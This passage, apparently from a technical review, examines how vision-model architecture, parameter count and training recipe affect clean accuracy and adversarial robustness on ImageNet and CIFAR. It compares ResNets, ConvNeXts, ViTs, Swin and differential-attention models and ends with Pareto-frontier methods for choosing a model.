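The size of the benefit from smooth activation functions is less certain. Xie and colleagues did not use AutoAttack on ImageNet, though their SiLU network's robust accuracy had nearly levelled off at 42.7% by 50 steps of PGD. Gradient masking is unlikely to explain the gain, since a smooth function gives the attacker better gradients too. But SiLU's 9.3-point gain does not carry over to every training recipe. In Peng and colleagues' ablation, SiLU added 3.5 points of robust accuracy and 2.1 points of clean accuracy to ResNet-50, and GELU added 2.5 and 1.4. Versions with learnable parameters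 did no better than plain SiLU.

On CIFAR-10, Xie and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 with AutoAttack at 8/255. Softplus raised robust accuracy by 2.3 points and GELU by 0.7, but SiLU and ELU lowered it significantly. SiLU and ELU also raised the error on training images, by 4.1 and 10.6 points, so those networks had trouble fitting the data. Xie and colleagues suspect that the training settings are the cause, because CIFAR-10 results are very sensitive to them. SiLU worked best on ImageNet, so testing it only on this CIFAR-10 setup would have been misleading.

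The number of activation functions per block also matters. ConvNeXt's designers cut it from the usual three to one because this raised clean accuracy under normal training. When Peng and colleagues did the same in an adversarially trained ResNet-50, robust accuracy dropped from 30.6% to 24.8%, averaged over the possible positions of the remaining activation. ConvNeXt is still among the most robust architectures, so the rest of its design must either compensate for the loss or change the effect of removing activations.

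### Depth and width

A network with a fixed number of parameters can have many narrow layers or fewer wide ones. Most ImageNet networks divide their blocks into stages, with the resolution falling from stage to stage. Peng and colleagues describe the balance by the width-depth ratio. If stage $i$ has $D_i$ blocks with $W_i$ channels in their 3×3 convolutions, the ratio for $n$ stages is

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{W_i}{D_i}.$$

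The first three stages of ResNet-50 have 3, 4 and 6 blocks with 64, 128 and 256 channels, so its average ratio of channels to blocks is (21.3 + 32 + 42.7)/3, or 32. Peng and colleagues trained networks with three to six stages and randomly chosen depths and widths. Clean and robust accuracy both tended to fall as the ratio rose, although training became unstable when the ratio was close to zero. The best networks had ratios between 7.5 and 13.5, which makes them much deeper and narrower than ResNet-50.

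They then rebuilt ResNet-50 with 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks and 36, 72, 140 and 270 channels in its four stages, which gives a width-to-depth ratio of 9.0. With almost the same number of parameters, clean accuracy rose from 56.1% to 57.9% and robust accuracy under PGD rose from 30.6% to 33.9%.

The ratio may not explain all of the improvement, because the new design also cuts the last stage, which the formula leaves out, from three blocks to one and from 512 channels to 270. Hanxun Huang and colleagues (2021) had found that shrinking the last stage of a Wide ResNet makes the network more robust and lowers its Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. The experiment with ResNet-50 does not separate the effect of shrinking the last stage from the effect of the ratio in the earlier stages.

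### Squeeze-and-excitation blocks

A squeeze-and-excitation block rescales the channels of a layer according to the content of the whole image. It averages each channel over all positions, passes the averages through a small two-layer network and multiplies each channel by the factor the network outputs for it. The reduction ratio $r$ sets the width of the network's middle layer, so 72 channels with $r=4$ give 18 units. The effect on robustness is hard to predict because averaging over the image can cancel scattered noise, but an attacker who changes the averages can rescale whole channels at once.

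On CIFAR-10, Shihua Huang and colleagues (2022) found that simply adding these blocks makes a network less robust. Peng and colleagues found the opposite on ImageNet, where blocks with a reduction ratio of $r=4$ raised ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 1.8 points and its robust accuracy under PGD by 2.1. They suspected that the reduction ratio explained the conflict, since the CIFAR-10 experiment had used only $r=16$. When they varied $r$ from 2 to 64 in a Wide ResNet, robustness fell as $r$ rose, but it dropped below that of a network without the blocks only when $r$ was above 32. The choice of $r=16$ therefore can't fully explain the earlier result.

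### Whether the gains add up

Peng and colleagues also applied their changes to ResNet-50 one after another. The table compares the gain from each change on its own with its gain in the sequence, in percentage points under ten-step PGD. The change to depth and width came first, so its two gains are the same.

| Change | Alone, clean | Alone, robust | In sequence, clean | In sequence, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
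| Depth and width | +1.80 | +3.28 | +1.80 | +3.28 |
| Stem: later downsampling | +1.03 | +2.49 | +0.15 (both stem changes) | +1.03 (both stem changes) |
| Stem: 96 channels | +1.24 | +1.47 | | |
| Squeeze-and-excitation | +1.78 | +2.05 | +2.22 | +1.53 |
| SiLU | +2.14 | +3.48 | +1.80 | +3.22 |
| Total | +7.99 | +12.77 | +5.97 | +9.06 |

The combined gain is about 70 to 75% of the sum of the separate gains. Most of the shortfall comes from the stem, whose two changes would add 4.0 points of robust accuracy if they were independent but add only 1.0 after the change in depth and width. SiLU keeps nearly all of its benefit. Applying the changes in a different order might divide the gains differently. Robust accuracy varied by about 0.1 to 0.3 points between repeated training runs, so every robust gain is probably real, but the stem's clean gain of 0.15 is too small to distinguish from chance.

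The combined design also holds up under AutoAttack. Peng and colleagues trained three networks from scratch with ordinary adversarial training, with and without all the changes:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63.9% → 70.2% | 35.0% → 44.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 67.1% → 71.9% | 39.8% → 46.3% |
| Wide ResNet-101 | 69.3% → 73.4% | 42.0% → 48.9% |

The same networks scored two to four points higher under 100-step PGD than under AutoAttack, but the gains from the redesign were slightly smaller. This makes it less likely that the single-component gains come from a weak attack, although none of these studies tested the depth-width rule or squeeze-and-excitation separately with AutoAttack on ImageNet.

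On CIFAR-10, the full set of changes raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 by 0.3 to 3.5 points, depending on the network and training method. For a Wide ResNet with 267 million parameters, the gain shrank from 1.9 points with the original images to 1.3 with a million generated images and 0.4 with 50 million. The finite-data explanation of the conflict between accuracy and robustness predicts this decline. But a smaller Wide ResNet gained 3.5 points both with and without a million generated images.

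### Normalisation layers

Normalisation layers keep the numbers inside a network in a stable range. Batch normalisation, which ResNets use, subtracts a channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation, both calculated over a batch of training images. After training, it uses fixed values for both, so it only rescales and shifts each channel. Layer normalisation, which ViT and ConvNeXt use, calculates the mean and standard deviation separately for each image, even at test time.

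Normalisation layers could affect robustness because dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies a perturbation along with the signal. Batch normalisation has an additional problem in adversarial training, because clean and perturbed images can have different statistics. Galloway and colleagues (2019) call batch normalisation a cause of adversarial vulnerability.

ImageNet ablations of the other components provide no comparable evidence that replacing batch normalisation with layer normalisation, or the reverse, would improve the trade-off. Peng and colleagues kept batch normalisation as the default in all their designs, and Singh and colleagues compared architectures that all use layer normalisation. Comparing a ResNet with a ConvNeXt cannot isolate the effect of normalisation, because their filters, activation functions and stems also differ.

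### Attention against convolution

Each output of a convolution depends on a small neighbourhood, whereas self-attention can combine distant patches, which may help a network use the shape of a whole object. But the network calculates the attention weights from the image, so an attacker can change them as well as the features.

In early comparisons under adversarial training, the differences between architectures came mostly from the training recipe. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, first trained the transformer XCiT-S with the strong augmentation that transformers usually need in normal training. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 28.7%, compared with 35.5% for a ResNet-50 with GELU. They then removed the strong augmentation, increased the perturbation budget gradually at the start of training and used more weight decay.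 Robust accuracy rose by 13.1 points, putting the transformer ahead of the ResNet-50. They also found that, under the new recipe, attacks with few steps were more effective against the network during training, so it learned from harder examples.

Their advice on augmentation does not apply to every training recipe. When Singh and colleagues started from normally trained networks, strong augmentation raised ConvNeXt-T's robust accuracy from 41.6% to 46.5% within 50 epochs. It made almost no difference for ViT-S until they extended training to 300 epochs. Training failed when they tried strong augmentation on a ConvNeXt with random initial weights.

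With one recipe for all architectures, attention has no general advantage. Debenedetti and colleagues' light recipe gave these results under AutoAttack:

| Architecture | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 22 million | 66.8% | 37.9% |
| XCiT-S12 | 26 million | 72.3% | 41.8% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 29 million | 71.6% | 44.4% |

Both other networks dominate ViT-S. XCiT has slightly higher clean accuracy than ConvNeXt but lower robust accuracy, so neither dominates the other.

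Singh and colleagues' comparison of ViT-S with Isotropic ConvNeXt-S is the cleanest test of attention itself, because the two models share a layout and are almost the same size. With patch stems and the full recipe, replacing attention with convolution made almost no difference: the ViT reached 69.2% clean and 44.0% robust accuracy, and the ConvNeXt reached 69.0% and 44.2%. With convolutional stems, the ViT was about two points better on both measures, so the value of attention seems to depend on how the network first processes the image.

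ConvNeXt-T, which also uses convolutions but lowers the resolution in stages, reached 48.6% with a patch stem, 4.4 points more than the isotropic version. ConvNeXt-T has six million more parameters, but the 4.4-point gap suggests that the staged layout matters more than the choice between attention and convolution.

Liu and colleagues concluded that adversarial training works much better on transformers than on convolutional networks, and attributed Swin's success to its combination of stages and self-attention. But their older convolutional networks were at a disadvantage. Reznik and colleagues point out that the ResNet-101 was trained on a shorter schedule with a different optimiser, while ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L were all trained for 300 epochs with stronger augmentation.

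Swin-L leads ConvNeXt-L by 2.2 points of robust accuracy at nearly the same size, but the comparison used only 1,000 images. For the smaller Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B from the same group, Singh and colleagues measured robust accuracies of 56.2% and 55.8% on 5,000 images, and clean accuracies that differ by 0.1 points. Staged layouts did well in both cases, and attention contributed little.

The choice of attack norm can matter more than any of these differences. After 250 epochs of training with convolutional stems, Singh and colleagues' ViT-B had 76.3% clean accuracy and 54.7% robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks, while their ConvNeXt-B had 75.9% and 56.1%, so neither dominates the other. Against ℓ2 attacks, the ViT-B scored 56.3% and the ConvNeXt-B 49.1%, so the ViT-B dominates on clean accuracy and ℓ2 robustness.

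### Differential attention

Differential attention is a newer design that aims to make attention more selective. Standard attention multiplies a table of weights $A$ by a set of feature vectors $V$. The differential version calculates two tables and subtracts one from the other:

$$\text{output} = (A_1 - \lambda A_2)V ,$$

where training adjusts λ from a starting value that is usually 0.8. Irrelevant weight that appears in both tables should cancel, much as noise-cancelling headphones remove background sound. One might expect the subtraction to remove adversarial noise too.

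Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, show why it can do the opposite. Let ρ be the size of the gradient of $A_2$ with respect to the input, relative to that of $A_1$, and let θ be the angle between the two gradients. The size of the gradient of the difference is then

$$\|\nabla A_1\|\sqrt{1+\lambda^2\rho^2-2\lambda\rho\cos\theta}.$$

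With λ = 0.8 and gradients of equal size, the factor multiplying $\|\nabla A_1\|$ is 0.2 if the gradients point the same way, 1.28 if they are at right angles and 1.8 if they point in opposite directions. In the last case, a perturbation that raises a weight in one table lowers it in the other, and the subtraction adds the two changes. Takahashi and colleagues argue that training encourages opposed gradients because the two tables must treat the same regions differently for the subtraction to sharpen anything. They often found opposed gradients in trained networks.

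Takahashi and colleagues compared small, normally trained ViTs with versions using differential attention (DiffViT) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With one attention layer, PGD fooled DiffViT more often than the standard ViT. DiffViT's sensitivity depended strongly on the starting value of λ. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 1/255, the attack success rate rose from 41% at λ = 0.5 to 85% at 0.8, then fell to 42% at 0.95, while the reported clean accuracies stayed between 85% and 87%. The fall above 0.8 does not follow from the gradient formula, and they attribute it to excessive cancellation.

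On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, they tested networks with four attention layers. The table gives the success rate of PGD.

| Budget | ViT | DiffViT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5/255 | 18.7% | 23.6% |
| 1/255 | 23.1% | 28.2% |
| 2/255 | 38.6% | 38.7% |
| 4/255 | 64.9% | 63.2% |

On full ImageNet, Takahashi and colleagues compared existing CLIP models with and without differential attention. The models with differential attention were slightly easier to fool, but only at the two smallest perturbation budgets. This effect was much weaker than on COCO or the CIFAR datasets.

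Adding layers can reverse the result. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation size of 1/255, DiffViTs became more robust to both PGD and AutoAttack as they got deeper, and eventually more robust than ordinary ViTs. At 4/255, the attacks succeeded on most images for both designs. Takahashi and colleagues explain the reversal by cancellation that builds up from layer to layer, but their formula for the depth at which it occurs doesn't support this explanation. The formula compares two numbers, each raised to the power of the number of layers, so the smaller number stays smaller at every depth. A reversal requires the average effect of a layer to change as the network gets deeper.

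Nearly all these results concern normally trained networks. In one experiment, adversarial training at 1/255 lowered the attack success rate against DiffViT on CIFAR-10 from 85% to 43%, and clean accuracy from 87% to 74%. Takahashi and colleagues did not train an ordinary ViT the same way, so it is unknown whether differential attention worsens the trade-off in adversarially trained networks.

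## Architecture compared with parameter count

Most of the component experiments changed a network's design while keeping its size nearly constant. Su and colleagues had made a broader claim in 2018, that architecture matters more for robustness than size does. To test it, researchers need two measurements under a single training recipe. Let $r(f,n)$ be the robust accuracy of family $f$ at $n$ parameters. The effect of architecture is the spread between families of equal size, and the effect of size is the gain within one family when it grows by a factor $k$:

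$$B = \max_f r(f,n) - \min_f r(f,n), \qquad W = r(f,kn) - r(f,n).$$

The claim is then that $B$ is larger than $W$, but this has no definite meaning until $k$ and the list of families are specified. If robust accuracy rises by 11 points for every tenfold increase in parameters, $W$ is 3 points for a doubling and 22 points for a hundredfold increase. Adding one badly designed family to the list can raise $B$ without changing $W$. Setting $k$ to about four is reasonable for ImageNet, where many families have a small version with about 25 million parameters and a large one with 90 to 100 million.

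### RobustART, the first aligned comparison

The 18 models in the 2018 study came from different developers with different training recipes. In *Robust ART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) trained 49 architectures from 15 families themselves, all without adversarial examples. Every network was trained for 100 epochs with the same augmentation and label smoothing. Only the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, differed. Convolutional networks used SGD, the simplest such rule. Transformers fail to train with SGD, so the other networks used AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight.

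The study used nine attacks at three budgets each. The ℓ∞ budgets were 0.5/255, 2/255 and 8/255. Its score is the share of correctly classified images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. A worst-case score counts only the images that the model classifies correctly under every attack.

At similar sizes, transformers were the most robust to adversarial attacks. MLP-Mixers, which replace attention with fully connected layers, came second and convolutional networks third. The five most robust networks under AutoAttack were all transformers: two sizes of ViTAE (a transformer with some convolution built in), two versions of ViT-B, and DeiT-B (a ViT trained with a method that needs less data). Swin was less robust than ViT and closer to the convolutional networks, which Tang and colleagues suggest is due to its local windows and staged layout. None of the five most accurate networks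 on clean images was among the five most robust.

However, the order of the families depends on the attack and its strength. Under PGD, the DeiTs were more robust than the ResNeXts (ResNets with grouped convolutions) at a perturbation size of 0.5/255 but less robust at 2/255. ViT was more robust than ResNet under AutoAttack but less robust under FGSM.

Two convolutional networks give cleaner evidence that architecture matters. The Wide ResNet-101 and RepVGG-B3, a modern relative of VGG, have almost the same parameter count and clean accuracy, and both were trained with SGD. Under PGD at 0.5/255, the Wide ResNet kept 36.6% of its correct answers and RepVGG kept 23.7%. Their worst-case scores were 9.6% and 4.1%. Differences in size, clean accuracy or training recipe cannot explain this gap.

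Size also mattered, since in most families, including the ResNets and the RegNetX networks, larger members were both more accurate and more robust. Su and colleagues had seen a similar but slight improvement with depth. The exceptions were mostly lightweight designs for phones. In MobileNetV2, MobileNetV3 and ShuffleNetV2, larger versions were not reliably more robust, and in EfficientNet robustness to ℓ∞ attacks fell as the networks grew.

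Input resolution may explain the EfficientNet result. The versions differ in parameter count and also in image size, which rises from 224 pixels for B0 to 240 for B1 and 260 for B2. Larger images can make a network easier to fool under ℓ∞ but harder under ℓ2, and the larger versions in this family were more robust to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks.

### About 1,200 searched networks

Tang and colleagues also tested about 1,200 networks taken from three supernets, two with ResNet blocks and one with MobileNetV3 blocks. A supernet is a large network trained so that many smaller ones can be cut out of it and used without further training. All networks from one supernet therefore share a training run, which removes differences in training recipe more completely than aligned settings do.

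Half of these networks, 200 from each supernet, varied freely in size. The larger ones were more robust to adversarial attacks in both ResNet supernets, but not in the MobileNetV3 one. For the other half, Tang and colleagues varied one property at a time:

- Larger input images lowered adversarial robustness in all three supernets, which supports the explanation for EfficientNet.
- More layers in the last stage raised it, whereas extra depth elsewhere had no clear effect.
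- Larger filters raised it when summed over the whole network, although no single stage accounted for the gain.

The result for the last stage is the opposite of what Hanxun Huang and colleagues found for adversarially trained Wide ResNets, where a smaller last stage helped. The best place to put parameters may therefore depend on whether the network is adversarially trained.

### Limits of an aligned recipe

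Tang and colleagues object to the 2018 claim because the earlier work ignored differences in training, which may have exaggerated the effect of architecture, and covered few models and attacks. Their experiments address both problems but do not compare the spread between architecture families with the gain from model size. They conclude that architecture family and size both matter.

Training every network with the same settings does not make the comparison fair, because one recipe can suit some architectures better than others. ViT-B/16 reached 66.7% clean accuracy with the aligned recipe and 75.1% with one designed for ViTs. However, its worst-case score at the smallest budgets fell from 22.3% to 18.7% with the ViT recipe, so the aligned recipe may have overstated the ViTs' robustness.

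The choice of optimiser affects the lightweight networks even more. Switching the largest MobileNetV3 from SGD to AdamW raised its clean accuracy from 69.2% to 73.6% and its score under PGD from 11.4% to 21.6%. An unsuitable optimiser could therefore be part of the reason these families don't benefit from size. The same switch mostly made ResNet and RegNetX less robust, so the difference in optimisers probably does not explain why the transformers beat the larger convolutional networks.

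### Size-matched models in the 326-model study

Hesse and colleagues compared architectures at equal size without training any models. They selected 46 convolutional networks and 46 transformers from their collection, matched to within a million parameters, with equal numbers from each kind of training. They left out convolutional networks designed before 2020 because ViT appeared that year. Both groups average 40 million parameters and 81% clean accuracy. Average relative robustness is 0.11 for the convolutional networks and 0.20 for the transformers.

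Hesse and colleagues do not mark this difference as statistically significant, although they mark a smaller one for damaged images. The omission may be an error in the table. With 46 models in each group, a gap this large would fail to meet even their loosest threshold (p < 0.2) only if the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.3, which is hardly possible when the averages are so close to zero.

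Other weaknesses matter more. Hesse and colleagues advise caution because they controlled other variables less tightly here than in their other comparisons. The scores come from FGSM and PGD at 8/255, the attacks that greatly overstated the benefit of long training recipes. The two groups are also very broad, so if Swin behaves like a convolutional network, as it did in RobustART, an average over all transformers hides part of the difference between families.

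Across all 326 models, parameter count has a rank correlation of 0.18 with relative robustness. It accounts for only about 3% of the variance in the robustness ranks, so size alone predicts very little in a collection this mixed. The correlation also reflects which families have large members and how their developers trained them, so it doesn't measure the effect of enlarging a given design.

### Parameter counts of adversarially trained models

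Size has a clearer effect among adversarially trained models. Reznik and colleagues list parameter counts for their 21 robust models, and several groups trained more than one size of the same design. Robust accuracy here means accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 on the same 1,000 images.

| Family and trainer | Parameters (millions) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| XCiT, Debenedetti | 26 → 46 → 104 | 43.1% → 47.0% → 49.6% |
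| ConvNeXt with convolutional stem, Singh | 29 → 50 → 89 → 198 | 50.1% → 53.6% → 58.5% → 60.5% |
| ViT with convolutional stem, Singh | 23 → 87 | 49.5% → 56.0% |
| Swin, Xu | 88 → 197 | 57.7% → 61.4% |
| Swin, Rodríguez-Muñoz | 88 → 197 | 53.1% → 55.5% |

Robust accuracy rises with size in every row. XCiT gains 6.5 points from four times as many parameters, which is equivalent to 11 points for a tenfold increase. The equivalent gain is 12 points for ConvNeXt, 11 for ViT, 11 for Xu and colleagues' Swins and 7 for the other Swins. Sampling error on 1,000 images could account for much of the variation between these rates.

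Across all 21 models, the rank correlation between parameter count and robust accuracy is 0.67, compared with 0.18 in the larger collection, where most models were trained normally. One likely reason is that adversarially trained networks can use extra capacity, as Mądry and colleagues argued. Another is that their scores at 4/255 are well above zero, so differences between them are visible. Some of the correlation may also come from the largest models being trained with the newest and most compute-intensive recipes.

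Parameter count is a poor guide to robustness across model families. Four of the models have a robust accuracy between 49.5% and 49.7%: a ViT-S with 23 million parameters, a ViT-B with 87 million, and an XCiT and a redesigned Wide ResNet with 104 million each. The ViT-S is also seven points more robust than the better of two ordinary Wide ResNet-50s, which have three times as many parameters.

Comparing XCiT with ConvNeXt at similar sizes seems to support the 2018 claim. The smallest XCiT, with 26 million parameters, reaches 43.1%, and the smallest ConvNeXt, with 29 million, reaches 50.1%. Quadrupling XCiT's size to 104 million parameters still leaves it slightly behind the smallest ConvNeXt, so it gains less than the 7.0-point difference between the two small models.

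But different groups trained these models. When Debenedetti and colleagues used their own recipe for both designs, ConvNeXt-T led XCiT-S12 by only 2.6 points. That comparison used a larger set of test images and a ConvNeXt with its original stem, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but the recipe probably accounts for more than half of the 7.0-point gap. Reznik and colleagues also note that only one trained copy of each model is available, so nobody can separate the properties of a family from those of a particular training run.

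### Robust fine-tuning on small datasets

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) varies architecture, size and training in a single grid. It concerns robust fine-tuning, in which developers take a network trained on a large dataset and use adversarial training to adapt it to a small one. The six small datasets include aircraft, flowers, cars and satellite images, with about 1,000 to 7,000 training images each. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about ImageNet classification.

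The grid has 19 architectures in three size groups: 5 to 10 million parameters, 25 to 30 million, and 80 to 90 million. They are convolutional, attention-based or hybrids of the two. With different kinds of pre-training, they give 40 starting networks. The study fine-tuned each with two losses, ordinary adversarial training and TRADES, and in three ways:

- updating all the weights for 50 epochs
- updating all the weights for 5 epochs
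- training only a new final layer for 50 epochs

There are 240 combinations per dataset and 1,440 in total. Training used ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255. The tests used clean images, images with noise or blur, and attacks under three norms.

The study tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for every combination, allowing each 140 minutes of computing time. This avoids RobustART's weakness of forcing an unsuitable training recipe on some architectures. But large networks get fewer trials in that time, and some combinations may have been tuned badly. CoaT-tiny, a small hybrid, averages 53% accuracy with TRADES and 20% with ordinary adversarial training, too large a difference for the loss alone to plausibly explain.

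*A Guide to Robust Generalization* does not report how much of the variation each factor explains, but its published scores are enough for a rough estimate. The averages below cover the 80 combinations that were fully fine-tuned for 50 epochs, across all six datasets and all five kinds of test.

| Factor | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Size | 29% (small), 34% (medium), 44% (large) |
| Type | 32% (attention), 41% (hybrid), 43% (convolutional) |
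| Loss | 34% (ordinary adversarial training), 42% (TRADES) |

By these averages, size makes a difference of 15 points, type 11 and loss 8. The extent of fine-tuning makes a larger difference than any of them. The best combination for each extent averages 66% after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, 30% when only the final layer is trained, and 26% after five epochs of full fine-tuning.

However, these averages don't provide the comparison needed to test the 2018 claim, because the size groups span more than a tenfold range and each type contains very different families. ViT and ConvNeXt allow a closer test, because the grid includes each at two sizes, with the same three kinds of supervised pre-training (ImageNet-1k, ImageNet-21k, and both in turn) and the same two losses. Each figure is an average over the six combinations of pre-training and loss.

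| Family | 25–30 million | 80–90 million | Gain from size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 23.0% | 31.7% | 8.7 points |
| ConvNeXt | 46.4% | 54.9% | 8.5 points |
| Gap between families | 23.4 points | 23.2 points | |

Here the gap between families is about the same at both sizes and almost three times the gain from tripling the parameters. Different groups pre-trained the two families, so differences in pre-training may still explain part of the gap. With TRADES, the small CoaT also beats every ViT-B in the grid, although it has at most an eighth of the parameters.

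The gap is weak evidence about attention in general. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* concludes that convolutional networks do better in these settings than the growing interest in attention would suggest. But only two of its 18 attention-based starting networks are Swins, and most of the others are plain ViTs or DeiTs. Among the large networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and then ImageNet-1k, Swin-B averages 58%, ConvNeXt-B 54% and ViT-B 25%. Swin and ConvNeXt both reduce the resolution in stages, unlike ViT, so the layout is again a more likely cause than the choice between attention and convolution.

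The benefit of size also depended on pre-training. From medium to large networks, the overall ranking score rose by 43% with ordinary supervised pre-training but by only 12% with adversarial pre-training. The study attributes the smaller rise to medium-sized robust networks already doing well, which left less room for improvement.

### The 2018 claim under a shared recipe

Several of the experiments described so far used nearly the same training for different designs and sizes. Together they allow a direct comparison of $B$ and $W$ for a roughly three- to fivefold increase in parameters.

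| Training | Designs | Gap between designs at similar size (points) | Gain from size (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debenedetti's light recipe | ViT, XCiT, ConvNeXt | 6.5 | 6.5 (XCiT) |
| Singh's full recipe | ViT and ConvNeXt, both with convolutional stems | 1.4 | 6.6 |
| Peng's adversarial training | Original and redesigned ResNets | 6.9 to 9.1 | 4.8 to 7.0 |
| *A Guide to Robust Generalization* | ViT, ConvNeXt | 23 | 9 |

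The first three rows give robust accuracy on ImageNet, while the last averages clean and perturbed accuracy on other datasets. Singh and colleagues also trained their smaller networks for 300 epochs and their larger ones for 250.

Whether architecture or parameter count matters more depends on the designs being compared. Quadrupling the parameters matters far more than choosing between two good modern designs, such as a ViT and a ConvNeXt that both have convolutional stems. Architecture matters more when one of the designs is poorly suited to the task. For example, Peng and colleagues' redesigned ResNet-50 reached 44.1% robust accuracy, while an original Wide ResNet-101 several times its size reached 42.0%.

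The 2018 claim that architecture matters more than size holds in a weaker form. Parameter count can't predict which of two families is more robust, and a better design can outweigh a severalfold difference in size. The evidence doesn't support the claim as a general rule. RobustART shows that architecture and size both clearly affect the robustness of normally trained networks, the kind Su and colleagues studied, but it doesn't put the two effects on a common scale.

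### Training at equal size

The 2018 comparison of architecture with size left out training, which can outweigh both. The Swin-Bs in the list that Reznik and colleagues compiled all have 87.8 million parameters, but differ by up to 18.9 points in robust accuracy because of training alone. At 11 points for each tenfold increase, a network would need about 50 times as many parameters to gain 18.9 points. This extrapolation is unreliable, but it shows how large the effect of training is compared with that of size. Some changes of training recipe have much less effect. The two Wide ResNet-50s in the list, from different groups, are only 2.4 points apart.

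The training recipe also changes how much a larger network helps. Going from Swin-B to Swin-L adds 2.4 points of robust accuracy with Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' recipe, 3.7 with Xu and colleagues' and 5.0 with Liu and colleagues'. The test set had only 1,000 images, so the differences between these gains are uncertain.

Architectures can respond very differently to the same change in training. Tang and colleagues retrained ViT-B/16 and Mixer-B/16, an MLP-Mixer, on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. At the smallest budgets, the ViT's worst-case score rose from 22.3% to 51.7% and the Mixer's from 19.9% to 32.4%. The gap between them thus grew from about 2 points under normal training to 19 under adversarial training.

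## Using the frontier to compare, search for and design models

Architecture, size and training each affect both clean and robust accuracy, so developers choosing or designing a model have to compare many candidates on at least two measures. The Pareto frontier can shorten the list if the measurements are comparable.

### A procedure for choosing a model

1. Fix the threat model, including the norm and the budget.
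2. Set a limit on size or computation.
3. Measure every candidate on the same images, at the same resolution and with the same attack.
4. Remove the dominated models.
5. Choose among the rest according to what the application needs.

The test case here is 15 adversarially trained models from a comparison by Singh and colleagues, each with fewer than 30 million parameters and with AutoAttack results on RobustBench's 5,000 ImageNet images. The table shows eight of the models. The attack budgets are 4/255 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2, and 75 for ℓ1, which limits the sum of all the changes.

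| Model | Parameters (millions) | Clean | Robust, ℓ∞ | Robust, ℓ2 | Robust, ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem, 3-step training | 28.6 | 72.70% | 50.16% | 49.00% | 24.16% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem, 2-step training | 28.6 | 72.72% | 49.46% | 48.42% | 24.52% |
| ConvNeXt-T, patch stem | 28.6 | 72.40% | 48.60% | 38.02% | 14.88% |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 22.8 | 72.56% | 48.08% | 50.40% | 26.68% |
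| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, convolutional stem | 23.0 | 70.02% | 45.90% | 49.24% | 27.84% |
| ConvNeXt-T, Debenedetti's recipe | 28.6 | 71.60% | 44.40% | 45.32% | 21.76% |
| XCiT-S12, Debenedetti's recipe | 26.0 | 72.34% | 41.78% | 46.20% | 22.72% |
| ResNet-50 (the more robust of two) | 25.0 | 67.44% | 35.54% | 18.16% | 3.90% |

Of the 15 models, only the two ConvNeXt-Ts with convolutional stems are on the Pareto frontier for clean accuracy and ℓ∞ robustness. They have the same design, but one was trained with two attack steps and the other with three. The three-step version classifies 35 more attacked images correctly and one fewer clean image. XCiT-S12 is not on the frontier because it is 0.36 points behind on clean accuracy and 8.4 points behind on robust accuracy.

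Whether a model is on the frontier can depend on how one measures size. If low parameter count is a third goal, the ViT-S with a convolutional stem joins the frontier because it has almost six million fewer parameters than ConvNeXt-T. If the third goal is low computation instead, ConvNeXt-T dominates the ViT-S, which needs 5.0 billion operations per image compared with 4.6 billion for ConvNeXt-T.

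Unequal test conditions can also put a model on the frontier. Testing the same ViT-S on images 288 pixels wide instead of 224 raises its clean accuracy to 73.7% and its robust accuracy to 49.3%. That clean accuracy would be the highest in the table if the other models' scores were still from 224-pixel images. When ConvNeXt-T is also tested at 288 pixels, it reaches 74.8% clean and 50.8% robust accuracy and dominates ViT-S again.

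For the last step, it helps to estimate how often attacks will happen. If a share $q$ of the images is under attack, a model with clean accuracy $a$ and robust accuracy $r$ is right on a share

$$(1-q)\,a + q\,r .$$

A normally trained Swin-L has 86.3% clean accuracy, while Liu and colleagues' robust Swin-L has 79.7% clean and 62.3% robust accuracy. If the normal model fails on every attacked image, the robust model is the better choice when more than about 9.6% of images are attacked. If an error under attack does ten times as much damage as an ordinary one, this threshold drops to about 1%.

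### Judging an architecture by its whole trade-off curve

A published model shows only one combination of accuracy and robustness for its architecture, and different training settings would have produced others. *Architecture Selection via the Trade-off Between Accuracy and Robustness* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed comparing architectures by their whole trade-off curves.

A network with weights $\theta$ has average loss $\alpha(\theta)$ on clean images and average loss $\beta(\theta)$ when an attacker applies the worst allowed perturbation. Each setting of the weights gives a point $(\alpha,\beta)$, and lower is better on both axes. An architecture's trade-off curve is the Pareto frontier of all the points its weights can produce.

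Nobody can try every setting of the weights, so Deng and colleagues trained each network several times to minimise

$$\xi\,\beta(\theta) + (1-\xi)\,\alpha(\theta)$$

with ξ set to 0.001, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.999, and joined the resulting points. They avoided exactly 0 because several networks may have the same lowest clean loss, and training on clean loss alone gives no reason to pick the most robust of them. The same problem arises in reverse at exactly 1.

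They also summarise the curve of an architecture $\mathcal{A}$ in one number, the extra clean loss of its most robust weights $\theta_\varepsilon$ compared with its most accurate weights $\theta^*$:

$$\Delta(\mathcal{A}) = \alpha(\theta_\varepsilon) - \alpha(\theta^*).$$

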